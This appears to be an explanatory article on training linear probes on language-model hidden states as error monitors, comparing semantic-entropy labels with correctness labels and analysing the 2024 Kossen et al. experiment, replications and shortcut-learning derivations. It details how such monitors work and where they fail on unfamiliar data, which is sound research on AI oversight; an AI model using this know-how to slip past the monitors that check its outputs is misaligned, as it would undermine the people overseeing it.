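# What to train an internal monitor to predict: the model's own uncertainty or external correctness

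## Probes, labels and the problem of new data

An internal monitor is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to flag outputs that may be wrong or unsafe. Language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true, and having a person or a second model check every output is slow or expensive. An internal monitor, by contrast, adds very little computation. Google DeepMind uses such monitors on public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

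To build a monitor, a developer collects examples, labels them, and trains a classifier to predict the labels. If the aim is to catch wrong answers, the obvious choice is an external label, which records whether an answer key, a web search or a human judge found the answer correct. The developer can also use an internal target, a label computed from the model's own behaviour without reference to the right answer, such as how much its answers vary when it gets the same question ten times. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Semantic Entropy Probes* and argued for the internal target.

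### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called a hidden state. A model with 30 layers that receives a 100-token question computes 3,000 hidden states before it starts its answer. Each one can contain thousands of numbers (2,560 for the model in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, 2026), which a person can't interpret just by reading them.

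A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a model's hidden state as input and predicts a label, while the model itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, using image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits because a probe, like a thermometer, should not change what it measures. They also pointed out that a researcher can fit a probe to any set of labels, so the choice of label has to be made on other grounds.

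A linear probe can only pick up information that is already in the hidden state, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between containing information and making it usable by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person would recognize the danger only from the picture. Similarly, a hidden state might contain enough information to work out a label, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

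The standard recipe, which Tillman and Mossing (2025) call the baseline for activation monitoring in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is logistic regression on the activations of one layer. For an error monitor it goes like this. The developer runs the model on a question and stores one hidden state h. The label y is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b, and it turns the hidden state into a probability of error:

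p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each number in the hidden state by its weight and adding up the results. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

over the n training examples. The sum penalises the probe for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The last term penalises large weights, and the developer sets its strength α by checking performance on examples held out of the fitting. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) has the same loss for a probe that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones; only the labels differ. The problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

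Once fitted, the probe adds almost no computation, because the model already computes its hidden states and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can withhold the answer, warn the user, or send the case to a slower but better checker.

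The developer also has to choose which token position to take the hidden state from. Kossen and colleagues use the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the last token of the answer. Using the earlier position avoids generating an answer that the system would then withhold, but the probe can only score the question because there is no answer yet.

### Why the monitor has to work on unfamiliar data

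Developers usually fit error probes on question-answering datasets such as TriviaQA (trivia) or BioASQ (biomedicine), because these include answers, but users then ask about other things. A test is in distribution when its examples come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution when they come from a different dataset, task or setting. Kossen and colleagues regard the out-of-distribution case as the realistic one, since a deployed model's inputs will rarely match the training data exactly.

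The same difficulty arises in a different domain with Google's Gemini monitors, which must handle inputs unlike those they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then tested them on material that included very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Training on long prompts too would have cost more than ten times as much and produced similar results.

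External labels have a further problem that a bigger budget does not easily solve. They exist only for questions whose answers somebody already knows, but a monitor is most useful on questions nobody has checked. The developer therefore has to rely on the probe for different kinds of questions from those used to train it.

A probe can work on one set of questions and fail on another because, with 2,560 weights to set and a few thousand examples, many different weight vectors can fit the training labels about equally well. If the harder questions in a training set also happen to be longer, a probe that detects length will look much like one that detects difficulty until it is tested on short, hard questions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a detector trained on labelled examples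 relies on future questions preserving the patterns in those examples.

### Two ways to score a monitor

The usual measure of an error detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a monitor gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones.

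AUROC does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high for a monitor whose probabilities are badly off. Calibration measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines a calibrated prediction as one whose probability matches how often the outcome occurs. If a calibrated monitor gives each answer in a set a 20% chance of error, about one in five of them should be wrong.

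A monitor can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and the reverse is also possible. Halving all of a calibrated monitor's probabilities leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the monitor then understates every risk by half. If 30% of the answers in a dataset are wrong, a monitor that outputs 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated on that dataset but gives no information about which answers are wrong.

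Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins of equal size and averaging the gap between predicted and actual frequencies. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which reflects both ranking and calibration. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

The model's own calibration also matters here, not just the monitor's. An internal target is a good stand-in for error only to the extent that the model's consistency matches its accuracy. For example, answers that the model gives in 70% of its attempts should be right about 70% of the time.

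### What "may be wrong" can mean as a label

The external label records whether one particular answer was judged correct. How the developer grades the answer depends on the task. In the code study above, an answer counts as correct if the program passes its unit tests. Kossen and colleagues grade short answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, and have GPT-4 compare longer ones with the reference. A probe trained on these labels is called a correctness probe, or in some papers an "accuracy probe". The labels are close to what the developer wants to know, but they cost money to collect, and the grader makes mistakes.

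In self-judgement, the model grades its own answers in place of an outside grader. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, lets the model answer and then asks, in a separate turn, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The model may reply only yes or no, and Lu takes the relative probability of "yes" as the judgement, dropping cases where it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the original answer, before the follow-up question appears, so it cannot simply copy the reply. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier used a similar method called P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) derives training labels for probes from a score based on the model's assessment of its own answers, without an answer key.

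In self-judgement, the model is asked a question about the world, but the label records only its reply. If the model endorses a false answer, that answer is labelled as good.

A monitor can also be trained to predict a mixed label, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, call this the expected success rate. They estimate it by grading K sampled answers to a question against the answer key and dividing the number correct by K. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set, which gave the classifier a target of two thirds.

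The label is mixed because the grades come from outside but apply to one particular model's answers. A different model would get a different share of correct answers on the same question. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses this share only as a training target because nobody can compute it at the moment of use without already having the correct answer.

The estimate is also noisy when K is small. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error is √(0.25/K), which is 0.22 with 5 samples and 0.07 with 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues used these two sample sizes, with 5 for their largest model because sampling from it took a lot of compute.

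### Calculating semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to a question spread over different meanings. Entropy is a standard measure of spread in a probability distribution. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Farquhar and colleagues group answers by meaning before computing the entropy, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and entropy computed over strings would count the difference in wording as uncertainty about the answer.

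The calculation has three steps.

1. Sample N answers to the same question. Both Farquhar and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues use N = 10. They sample at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities and does not always pick the likeliest one.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each logically implies the other. A separate language model makes this judgement. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none of them matches.
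3. Take the entropy of the group shares. If group k contains nₖ of the N answers, its share is pₖ = nₖ/N, and the semantic entropy is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups by meaning, with 7, 2 and 1 answers. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms of the sum are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230. The semantic entropy is therefore about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

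The formula for a group's share in Kossen and colleagues mistakenly divides the group's count by K, which in their notation is the number of groups. The divisor should be the number of samples, as it is in Farquhar and colleagues. In the example, dividing by the number of groups would give the largest group a probability of 7/3, which is greater than 1. The mistake is easy to make because other papers, such as *HalluScan* (2026), use K for the number of samples.

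This count-based version of the measure is called "discrete". Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but Kossen and colleagues use the counts to label their training data. They classify each entropy value as high or low, choosing the cut-off that leaves the values on each side as close as possible to that side's average. A semantic entropy probe predicts this label from one hidden state. The ten samples are needed only during training; afterwards the probe needs a single pass through the model.

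Step 2 requires some judgement. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model is asked when a television service launched and sometimes answers "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the method puts the answers in separate groups and counts the model as uncertain, even though every answer was right.

The table shows three of the labels for the same ten answers. It leaves out self-judgement, which cannot be calculated from counts and requires asking the model.

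| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Share correct | External label for the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 7, 2, 1; the seven are right | 0.80 | 0.7 | Correct |
| Split 7, 2, 1; the two are right | 0.80 | 0.2 | Wrong |
| All the same, and right | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| All the same, and wrong | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

Semantic entropy is the same in the first two rows because its calculation doesn't use the right answer. It is also zero for ten identical wrong answers, and Farquhar and colleagues expressly exclude such confident errors from what their method can detect. Semantic entropy can also be high when most answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues mention the request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 (one that is a product of smaller whole numbers). A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, but its entropy would be high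 because its answers would fall into many groups.

Semantic entropy also describes a question, whereas an external label or a self-judgement describes a single answer. If a model answers the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the two answers have different external labels but the same semantic entropy, so even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy could not be used to tell them apart.

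Of the four labels, only the external label directly records whether the answer the user sees is wrong, which is a reason to train on it. But after training, the developer has only the probe's prediction of the label, and a less direct label might be easier to predict on new data. The test for every label is the AUROC with which its probe separates wrong answers from right ones, as marked by an external grader, on data unlike the training set.

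## The 2024 experiment that compared the two labels

Kossen and colleagues published such a test in June 2024 and presented it at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop that year. They trained some probes to predict semantic entropy and others to predict correctness, using the same models and questions, and compared how well each kind identified wrong answers. The two kinds did about equally well on new questions from the training dataset. On questions from other datasets, the semantic entropy probes did better with every model. The case for internal targets starts from this result, though parts of the set-up could have contributed to it.

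### Training the two probes

The questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google). The models were given only the question and had to answer from memory. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini, which are open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model five worked examples and asked it to answer as briefly as possible, which produced answers of about 15 characters. For long answers, they asked Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B for one complete sentence, which produced answers of about 100 characters.

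For each question, the model first generated one answer, using the most likely token at each step, and the researchers stored its hidden states. They then computed semantic entropy from ten more sampled answers. They limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and within those to the top 90% of the probability, so very unlikely answers rarely appeared. They used DeBERTa-Large to group short answers by meaning and GPT-3.5 to group long ones.

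The cut-off γ between high and low entropy is the value that minimises

Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

where H is a question's semantic entropy, the first sum covers the questions below γ, the second covers those above it, and H̄ is the average of each side. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. A cut between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.21, while a cut between 0.3 and 0.5 gives 1.25. The procedure therefore puts the cut in the wide gap. The authors also tried an even split, with the same number of questions on each side, and it did slightly worse.

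The correctness probe also uses the stored hidden states, but its label comes from grading the model's first answer, not the ten samples. Both probes are logistic regressions with the default settings of the scikit-learn library. Each was trained on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones.

For their summary results, the authors joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers into one vector. Each layer of Llama-2-7B contributes 4,096 numbers, so the probe had 20,480 weights and at most 2,000 training examples. For the 70-billion-parameter models it had 40,960 weights, and only 1,000 examples when the answers were long. A probe with so many more weights than examples can usually fit its training labels perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which of the many perfect fits it learns. The authors left that penalty at its default for both probes. A heavier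 penalty tends to help most when labels are noisy, so tuning it might have helped the correctness probe more.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

On familiar data, the semantic entropy probes separated high from low entropy, the label they were trained to predict, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probing the last token of the question instead of the last token of the answer lowered the AUROC only slightly.

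The important test for a monitor is how well the same probes detect wrong answers. On familiar data, Kossen and colleagues report the average difference between the two kinds of probe for each of six combinations of model and answer length. The differences range from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the entropy probe to 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probe, where a point is 0.01. None is more than three standard errors from zero. Even a tie is a good result for the entropy probe, because it was trained without information about which answers were right.

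To measure performance on unfamiliar data, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The table gives the entropy probe's average lead, with standard errors, and the layers each probe used.

| Model | Answers | Entropy probe's lead (points) | Layers, entropy probe | Layers, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 | 28–32 of 32 | 12–16 |
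| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 | 21–25 of 32 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 | 28–32 of 32 | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 | 76–80 of 80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 74–78 of 80 | 76–80 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 6.2 ± 1.9 | 76–80 of 80 | 31–35 |

A 10-point lead means that the entropy probe correctly orders ten more of every hundred pairs of a wrong and a right answer. That is a large difference between monitors that take the same compute to run.

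All six averages are positive, but two may not be distinguishable from zero. If each standard error was calculated across the four datasets, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side of the average, and the intervals for Mistral-7B and for short answers from Llama-2-70B include zero. The six averages are also not independent, because they all use the same four datasets. With Llama-2-7B, the lead was especially large on BioASQ, and one unusual dataset out of four can change an average substantially.

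The tasks the authors call new are also fairly similar to the old ones. All four datasets consist of factual questions with short reference answers. The experiment did not cover summaries, code or long chains of reasoning.

Neither probe matched the methods that sample several answers at the time of use. Kossen and colleagues computed semantic entropy directly from ten samples, and also tested a version of P(True) in which the model sees ten of its own sampled answers before judging one. Both methods did better than the probes but required ten extra generations for every question. The entropy probe approximates the first method, so its lower performance is unsurprising. Kossen and colleagues expect more training data to narrow the gap, but they did not test a larger set. The entropy probe needs no answer key, so it could be trained on more questions than the other probe, but the comparison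 used training sets of equal size.

### Adding the source passage

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy probe's output changes when the model's uncertainty changes. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find. The researchers normally left the passage out, but in this experiment they put it before the question and ran Llama-2-7B again, using a probe trained only on prompts without passages.

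With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Most of the probe's estimated probabilities of high entropy were around 0.9 without the passage, and the whole distribution moved down with the passage. The authors conclude that the probe captures semantic entropy and does not rely on a spurious correlation.

The score fell even though the question did not change, so the probe was not responding only to the question's topic or wording. However, the prompt also became longer and contained a block of text, and either change might have lowered the score by itself. Adding an irrelevant passage of similar length would have tested this, because the score of a probe that follows uncertainty should stay high when the passage doesn't help.

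The experiment also gives little evidence about which label is better. Accuracy and entropy changed together, so a good correctness probe should have responded to the passage too, but the authors do not report running one.

Llama-2-7B's starting accuracy of 26% is much lower than the 64.8% reported elsewhere in the paper for short TriviaQA answers, and the difference is unexplained. The prompt may be the cause, since the template for the passage experiment has no worked examples and the usual short-answer template has five. The average entropy of 1.84, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, is consistent with a model that is usually wrong. The direction of the change would probably hold with a better baseline, but the size of the effect may depend on this unusually poor one.

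### Two explanations for the lead

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy may be easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model. Correctness depends on facts outside the model and on a grader that makes mistakes. As evidence, they report that on familiar data, the entropy probes had clearly higher AUROCs for predicting high versus low entropy than the correctness probes had for predicting right versus wrong answers.

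Part of that difference may come from the number of answers behind each label rather than from whether the label is internal. The entropy label summarises ten answers, while the correctness label records the grade of one. If a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, the grade of a single answer is close to a coin flip, and even a perfect estimate of the model's odds could not predict it. Ten answers to the same question, however, will almost always show some disagreement. A developer could remove much of this noise from an external label by grading ten answers and training on the share that were correct, but the experiment has no probe trained on such a label.

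The results on BioASQ show another way a label can be easy to predict. With Llama-2-7B, the entropy probe reached a very high AUROC on this dataset, even from early layers, which probably contain little information about the answer. The likely cause, according to the paper, is yes/no questions, which are common in BioASQ and rare in the other three datasets. If a model can only answer yes or no, its answers form at most two groups, and the entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Ten different answers to an open question give an entropy of 2.30. Any cut-off above 0.69 therefore labels every yes/no question as low entropy, including those on which the model is guessing.

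A probe can do well on such data by recognising the form of the question, and the internal label is the one that allows this shortcut. The anomaly affects entropy prediction within BioASQ, so it does not directly explain the lead on unfamiliar data. But it makes the ease of predicting entropy weaker evidence that the model represents entropy clearly. The paper does not report results with the yes/no questions removed.

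Their other explanation is that a correctness probe might rely mainly on recognising a field of knowledge in which the model is often right or often wrong. That cue works on the training dataset but is useless where the field rarely comes up. They suggest that an entropy probe may instead detect something more general, such as the model's failure to find the relevant facts.

The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the authors present both as possibilities. The results fit dataset-specific cues somewhat better. If semantic entropy were simply easier to read, the entropy probe might also be expected to do better on familiar data, where the two probes performed about equally. But entropy is only a stand-in for error, and a cleaner signal could have made up for that less direct label and produced the tie. The difference matters to a developer, who would address noisy labels with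 better grading and dataset-specific cues with more varied training data.

### Design choices that could have changed the lead

The paper contains conflicting descriptions of the test on unfamiliar data. The main text describes training on one dataset and evaluating on the rest, but the captions of two figures describe training on all the datasets except the one under test. For the table above, the appendix confirms that each probe trains on a single dataset and that the score for a test dataset is the average over the three probes trained on the others. The captions belong to layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which either followed a different procedure or are described incorrectly.

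The difference matters because a correctness probe's performance depends heavily on the variety of its training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to measure such effects. It scores each probe by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the answers the probe ranks as least reliable are discarded. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. With Llama-3.1-8B and short answers, a correctness probe scored 0.63 on familiar data. It scored 0.46 after training on nine other datasets, but only 0.26 after training on a single other question-answering dataset. Each probe was trained on 1,800 examples, so the loss came from the lack of variety or from the particular dataset. That dataset contained medical questions, which are probably less similar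 to the test questions than NQ Open is to TriviaQA.

Training on one dataset is therefore a hard test for a correctness probe, and a developer with several labelled datasets would not choose to do it. The semantic entropy probe's lead of 7.7 to 10.5 points might shrink if both probes were trained on a mixture of datasets. It might also grow, because a correctness probe could learn to recognise which dataset a question came from. Llama-2-7B answered 65% of TriviaQA questions correctly and only 24% of SQuAD questions, so a probe trained on both could score well this way, but this would not help on a third dataset. Stacey and colleagues did not train probes on semantic entropy, so their results do not show whether the lead would shrink or grow.

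Kossen and colleagues chose the layers separately for each kind of probe, based on performance on familiar data. This could put one kind at a disadvantage, because the layer that works best on familiar data may not be the best for transfer. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, averaged over six models, correctness probes on the middle and last layers scored almost the same on familiar data (0.59 and 0.55), but they scored 0.20 and 0.05 when trained only on different tasks.

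With Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B, however, the correctness probe used the middle layers and the entropy probe used the last ones. If the choice of layers mattered there, it probably helped the correctness probe, which still performed worse. The comparison is less certain for Llama-2-70B, because both probes used layers close to the end and a correctness probe on the middle layers might have closed some of the gap. The correctness probe for Phi-3 Mini also used late layers.

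The grading of short answers is a more likely source of bias, because Kossen and colleagues graded them by word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "United Kingdom" and the model writes "Britain", no words match and the correct answer is labeled wrong. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes for Qwen-3-8B on three kinds of correctness label and found that a language model's grades consistently produced better probes than word overlap. Stacey and colleagues compared a language model's grades with those of a smaller model that checks factual consistency. On short answers from datasets left out of training, using the language model's labels instead of the smaller model's raised the score from 0.61 to 0.72 when a language model also graded the test.

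The experiment tested Llama-2-70B on both short and long answers, which allows a rough check of whether poor grading held back the short-answer correctness probe. The entropy probe beat the correctness probe by 7.9 points on short answers, graded by word overlap, and by 2.2 points on long ones, graded by GPT-4. We would expect a smaller lead on long answers if poor grading had been a factor, but the long-answer run also had half as many training examples and used a different model to group answers by meaning.

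In the long-answer run with Llama-2-70B, the researchers also dropped training questions whose entropy lay between the 55th and 80th percentiles, to separate the high and low groups further. This mildly improved the entropy probe. The same filter did not improve the correctness probe, so they used it only for the entropy probe. The entropy probe led by 2.2 points in this run, so a mild improvement matters more than it would with a lead of 10. They did not need the filter for Llama-3-70B, where the lead was 6.2 points.

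### Replications and related tests since 2024

Later studies have also found that correctness probes transfer poorly. Srey and colleagues tested five models on seven datasets and found that probes performed clearly worse on a new dataset, and worse still when the type of task also changed. Raw hidden states, the input that Kossen and colleagues used, lost much of the advantage they had on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues also found poor transfer in a larger study, where most transfer scores were close to zero for answers averaging 37 words.

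How much a correctness probe loses on new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted correctness probes on one dataset, tested them on two others, and measured each probe's margin over always guessing the more common class. With Llama, the average margin was 18.9 percentage points on the training dataset and 15.2 on the others, so the probe kept 81% of it. Gemma's margin was larger than Llama's on the training dataset but negative on the others. Qwen's was small even on the training dataset. A comparison of the two labels on five models, three of them from the Llama family, may therefore not hold for other models.

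The other half of the finding, that entropy probes lose less, has had fewer direct tests. The original code is public, so other researchers can rerun the training. The developer itsmemala reuses it in *Cross Layer Attention Probing* to provide a baseline for a different kind of probe. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt both probes to combine their scores. It made the penalty on large weights ten times heavier than scikit-learn's default, but still chose each probe's layer separately, by its performance on familiar data.

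*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows that the finding cannot hold for every dataset. The researchers computed semantic entropy from five samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Entropy separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes on the hidden states scored 0.77 to 0.92. A probe that predicted this entropy perfectly would also score 0.58. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The smallest nonzero entropy for five samples is 0.50 (a four-to-one split), so more than three quarters of the wrong answers must have come from questions on which all five samples agreed.

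This result shows that the entropy probe's lead depends on the four original datasets having relatively few confident errors, but it is not a replication of the 2024 experiment. It used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which show less disagreement than the original ten at a temperature of 1. The 0.58 is also for entropy itself, not for a probe's transfer to new data.

A developer may not need either probe for short answers. As a baseline, Stacey and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to its whole answer, which requires no training and is available as soon as the model has written the answer. On short answers, this baseline scored 0.57 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 with Gemma-2-9B, while semantic entropy from sampling scored 0.51 and 0.53. No correctness probe on its own beat the probability baseline on short answers from unfamiliar datasets. Two hybrids that partly relied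 on the same probability beat it with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.59 and 0.61, but only after training on a broad mixture of other datasets.

Kossen and colleagues compared their probes with a low-compute baseline of this type, but averaged the log probability over the answer's tokens. Perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as that average, scored only 0.45 and 0.48 in Stacey and colleagues' tests. The 2024 experiment therefore does not show whether an entropy probe would beat the stronger baseline, whole-answer probability, on short answers. This comparison matters little on long answers, because both whole-answer probability and sampled semantic entropy scored near or below zero.

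## The argument for internal targets, premise by premise

Kossen and colleagues explain their preference for the internal target in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The activations contain the internal quantity in a form that a probe can read.
2. Correctness labels reward a probe for learning shortcuts more than internal labels do.
3. The link from the activations to the internal quantity therefore holds on new data better than the link to correctness.
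4. The internal quantity still tracks error on new data.

The first three premises imply only that the probe will keep predicting uncertainty. Using that uncertainty to predict error requires the fourth. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes may learn to recognise fields of knowledge, but they do not formalise premise 2 or calculate what is lost by relying on premise 4. The derivations below do both by applying known mathematics to probes, under assumptions that can fail.

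### Reading uncertainty from one hidden state

We can reasonably expect some version of premise 1 to be true, because the model computes its answers from its hidden states, so all of those states together must determine how widely the answers vary. But a probe usually reads the hidden states at only one token position. At the end of the question, the last layer's hidden state fixes the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Later tokens also depend on hidden states at other positions, which the probe doesn't read.

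Suppose the model is about to write "She was born in" and is uncertain which city to name. The first word is certain, so it doesn't reveal the uncertainty about the city. The probe can detect that uncertainty only if the model has already represented it by the end of the question and a weighted sum can extract it.

### Why correctness labels reward shortcuts

Suppose half the questions in a training set are about biography and half about chemistry, and the model gets 90% of the biography questions right but 40% of the chemistry questions. A probe that detects only the topic gives every chemistry answer the same high error score and every biography answer the same low one. Chemistry accounts for 6/7 of the wrong answers, and biography for 9/13 of the right ones. A random wrong answer therefore gets a higher score than a random right one with probability 6/7 × 9/13, or 0.59. The two tie with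 probability 0.36, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.77.

If the two rates were swapped on another dataset, perhaps because its chemistry questions were elementary and its biographies obscure, the same probe would score 0.23, much worse than guessing. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) calls this a domain shortcut and reports finding it in datasets that researchers use to test error detectors.

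To see when training rewards such a cue, let Y be the training label, S the model's uncertainty signal, and Z a cue such as the topic. The conditional mutual information

I(Y; Z | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, Z)

measures how much Z reveals about the label to someone who already knows S. Here H(Y | S) is the average entropy of the label that remains once S is known. It is also the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach using S alone. I(Y; Z | S) is therefore the most that a probe already using S can gain by adding the topic.

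If S determines the label, as it does when the label only records whether S is above a cut-off, then I(Y; Z | S) is zero. Estimating the label from ten samples adds noise, but I(Y; Z | S) stays at zero if that noise is unrelated to the topic. When the label is correctness, I(Y; Z | S) is positive if the rate of confident errors varies by topic.

The table shows two ways in which the model could reach the same 90% and 40%.

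| | All errors come with high uncertainty | Most chemistry errors are confident |
|---|---|---|
| Biography questions with low uncertainty | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Chemistry questions with low uncertainty | 25% | 87.5% |
| Right when uncertainty is low, biography | 100% | 100% |
| Right when uncertainty is low, chemistry | 100% | 43% |
| Right when uncertainty is high, either topic | 20% | 20% |
| I(correctness; topic \| S) | 0 | 0.22 nats |

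A probe that reads only the topic scores 0.77 in both cases. But when all errors come with high uncertainty, the topic adds nothing to a correctness probe that reads S. When most chemistry errors are confident, adding the topic to S lowers the best log loss from 0.59 to 0.36, so training pushes the correctness probe to use the topic. Training on the same questions doesn't push an entropy probe to use the topic, because the model is uncertain equally often in both subjects.

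A probe is sometimes right to use the topic. If the model is confidently wrong about chemistry wherever the model is used, the topic is a good cue, and a probe that ignores it will miss those errors. The topic is a shortcut only if the pattern changes on new data. I(Y; Z | S) can't show whether the pattern will change, because it describes only the training data.

### Can an internal label teach the same shortcut?

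One objection is that uncertainty also varies by topic. If all errors come with high uncertainty, the model in the example is uncertain about 75% of chemistry questions and only 12.5% of biography questions. A probe that reads only the topic would then separate high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.82, higher than its 0.77 for predicting errors. In practice, an internal label allowed this kind of shortcut on the yes/no questions in BioASQ.

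A probe doesn't need the topic if it can read S directly, but this reply depends on a strong version of premise 1. Suppose the probe's reading of S is right only 80% of the time in each topic. A reading of "uncertain" is then correct 92% of the time in chemistry but only 36% of the time in biography. The probe can therefore predict entropy much better by also using the topic.

Premise 2 can even reverse when the probe reads S imperfectly. If all errors come with high uncertainty, correctness in the example is a noisy copy of the entropy label. Topic therefore helps an imperfect probe predict entropy more than correctness, so training on the internal label rewards the topic shortcut more. Which label encourages the shortcut more depends on how well the probe reads S and how much confident errors vary by topic.

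Mutual information also counts information that a linear probe can't use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring only what a chosen type of probe can use. The method trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the representation of interest, then subtracts the first probe's performance from the second's. A developer could use an entropy probe's score as the baseline and add the topic, which would show how much the topic improves a probe's predictions of each label.

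Even perfect access to S may not be enough. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed data in which one input always equals the label, so that I(Y; Z | S) is zero. A second input, the shortcut, matches the label in 90% of training examples and is ten times larger. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but got less than 40% right on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

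The classifier failed because logistic regression on separable data tends towards the solution that needs the smallest weights. The shortcut is large, so a small weight on it classifies most examples, and the classifier can use the noise to memorise the exceptions. The problem persisted even with a penalty on large weights. An entropy probe could fail in the same way if the topic is a much larger component of the hidden state than uncertainty.

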